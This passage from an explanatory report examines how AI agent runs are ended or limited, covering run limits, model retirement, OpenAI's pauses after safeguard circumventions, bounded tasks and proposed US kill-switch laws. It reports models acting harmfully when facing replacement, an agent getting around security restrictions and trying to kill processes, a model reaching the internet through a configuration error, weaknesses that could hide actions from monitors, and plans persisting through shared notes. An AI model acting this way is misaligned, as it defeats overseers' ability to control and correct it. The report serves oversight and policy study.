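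Policy can also end a run. Zhu and Cai list termination rules, cost limits, approval gates and checkpoints among the parts of the program around a model. These limits are outside the model, so they can hold even if the agent would prefer to continue. They are also easy to change. An operator can usually raise a two-hour limit to twenty hours in a few seconds.

### Retired models and the people who want them back

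A developer can end every future run of a model by retiring it. Users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025, which kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, despite another campaign. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that can be hundreds of thousands of people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

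Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retirement and record any preferences they expressed about later models, without promising to act on them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to take such actions.

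Whether a promise to store the weights works probably depends on what the model has learned to call "I", as the effect of replacement did in Hao and Ho's experiment. If the character thinks it is the running process, storing the weights doesn't preserve what it considers itself to be.

Stored weights can't pursue a plan, because they compute nothing until someone loads them. But preserving them makes retirement reversible. Any hostile tendency in the weights will still be there if a researcher or a paying customer runs the model again ten years later. This risk seems small compared with the risk from models in daily use, and researchers need an old model's weights to find out what went wrong with it.

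### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

Developers can also stop using a model without retiring it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to the internal model behind the Erdős result. During limited internal use, the model had got around security restrictions to finish its tasks, where earlier models had usually given up. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour.

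OpenAI blames the failure partly on how its safeguards worked. Many of them examined one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. An agent that runs for "hours, days, or even weeks" can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable, and it has time to discover what the safeguards miss.

Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

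- It built new tests from the incidents, so that the tests resembled long real-world use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at this as runs got longer. This training kept the model aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
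- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

The second change is relevant to the earlier experiments on goal drift, which also found that an agent's own history can weaken the effect of its instructions. OpenAI fixed at least part of the problem through training, without having to shorten the runs.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays were an imperfect test, because it couldn't reconstruct the environments exactly and the model doesn't do the same thing every time.

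By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards by that model. It had begun with strict monitor settings and was adjusting them to interrupt people less. Microsoft had also started with strict turn limits for Bing and then loosened them, but those limits had prevented long conversations from happening, whereas OpenAI could try to measure what its monitor missed.

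### The later pauses

More pauses followed within weeks. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal use of the models resumed the same day. OpenAI had sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its sealed environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access during training of its most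 advanced models.

METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It isn't publicly clear whether all of these environments are back in use. The company's overall work didn't slow much, if at all. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

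A pause like this ends or suspends thousands of runs, including any that were carrying out an unwanted plan. The weights remain, as do the notes unless someone deletes them. The pause achieves little unless people use the time to look through the records and repair the safeguards. OpenAI's decision to bar internet access will probably affect the next agents more than the weeks-long pause itself.

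### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

Eric Drexler made the best-known case for keeping AI systems to limited tasks in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people want AI for the services it can perform, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a proof. Each service has a definite product that a system can deliver in limited time and with limited resources, so the task doesn't require the system to have long-term goals.

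On this view, even very capable AI need not be a single agent with lasting goals. To build a bridge, one system could propose several designs and another could look for faults in them. People would choose a design, and other systems would plan the construction and check the work. Even a ten-year maintenance plan would not need a long-running agent, because the planning system stops once it delivers the plan. Drexler thought that strong optimisation could even help with safety, because training a system hard to do one bounded job at the lowest cost leaves it less room to spend effort on anything else.

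A bounded task limits what an agent is asked to do and what it can access, as well as how long it runs. A coding agent with a one-hour limit could still have all the company's code, a password for the live website and the instruction to "increase sales". A bounded task would give it one fault to fix, a copy of the relevant files and no way to publish the result itself. An agent with a hostile goal could still hide a flaw in the repair, but someone else would check the repair before it reached customers.

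Zhu and Cai, drawing on the study of current agents, similarly recommend that operators widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that it stays within its permissions, that its failures are detected, that recovery is safe and that people can step in at the right moment. They treat how long an agent runs as secondary, and point out that a laboratory system which can only run approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent with a less consequential job and unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

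### Many bounded runs, one long project

Bounded tasks can still add up to a long project, because someone can join them together, as Drexler's scheme intends. In the research project with nine Claude agents, the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings to a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project studied, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Each agent worked for about 89 hours on average. If Anthropic had instead used 800 agents for an hour each, they could still have carried on the project through the forum, although they would have spent much more of their time reading it.

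To keep such parts from conspiring, Drexler suggested that operators could use systems that differ in their training and in what they know, and restrict what passes between them. A hostile designer then can't count on a checker that shares its aim. But companies have strong reasons to do the opposite, because copying the best model is easier than training several different ones, and letting the copies communicate makes them more productive. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board used the same model.

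OpenAI concluded that a monitor that reads one action at a time can miss what a run is doing. Likewise, reading one run at a time can miss what many runs are doing together. Shorter runs make this worse if they spread the evidence of one plan over more transcripts.

### What the limits cost

Short limits also waste work. Suppose a job requires T hours of productive work, each run may last L hours, and each new run spends h hours reading notes before it can continue. The total running time is then about T × L / (L − h). For a 40-hour job with 15 minutes of reading per run:

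| Limit on each run | Number of runs | Total running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | About 5 | 41 hours |
| 1 hour | 53 | 53 hours |
| 30 minutes | 160 | 80 hours |
| 15 minutes | No number is enough | The job never ends |

An eight-hour limit costs almost nothing here, while a half-hour limit doubles the bill.

If each half-hour run does only 15 minutes of productive work, a job that needs 40 hours of such work takes 160 runs. Better notes would reduce the time lost in each run, but they would also help an unwanted plan carry over from one run to the next.

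Limiting memory has a similar drawback. An assistant that forgets everything each night can't build up a plan, but it also can't remember that its user is allergic to nuts. Operators can reduce this loss by keeping only some kinds of memory. For example, a programming agent could start each run with the code and a list of open tasks, but without free-form notes from earlier agents. This leaves fewer places to store a plan, though an agent could still store one in the code. Clearing memory once does little if agents can write to a shared place again. After OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July, a new message board appeared within two days.

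Limits on access seem to give the most protection relative to their drawbacks. An agent with the password to a company's payment system could do a lot of harm in 45 seconds, while one confined to a sealed environment can do little even in a month, if the seal holds. Operators can also end access when the task ends. If a password works for only one folder and expires after the run, a later run may find a plan in its notes and still be unable to carry it out. This doesn't help when the plan needs only the access that the assigned task also needs, because the operator will keep renewing that access.

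Run length still affects what an agent can learn about its restrictions. OpenAI's long-running model found gaps in its restrictions because it kept trying. A limit on run length would have stopped some of those attempts and given people a regular chance to review the record before the next run. For most uses, a generous limit with a real review at the end looks better than a very short one that everybody extends without reading the record.

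### Proposed shutdown laws

In the United States, several members of Congress want to require that somebody can always stop an advanced AI system. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describe the main bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports the situation as of 26 November.

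| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the ability to stop their systems, and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
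| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch in advanced models, which the companies themselves would control | Senate attempt to fast-track it failed on 16 September; House bill of the same name introduced on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the national standards institute write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling agents | Introduced on 15 September |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of these on shutdown. It would apply to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

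As written, the bill leaves a gap in its coverage of the longest runs. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had never released.

Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act because he thought its requirement was too open-ended. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but the bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, rejected this as a further delay.

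Security specialists told ITPro that shutting down AI would raise practical problems. Gary Barlet of Illumio expects that switching off a widely used model could disrupt businesses overnight, especially if the rules for doing so are unclear. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point notes that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. That would include every downloaded copy of an open model.

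In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Coverage is especially hard to define for language agents, because an order could apply to one process, one customer's account or every run of a model. If the order stops only the process and leaves the agent's notes and passwords in place, the operator's program may use them to start the next run a minute later.
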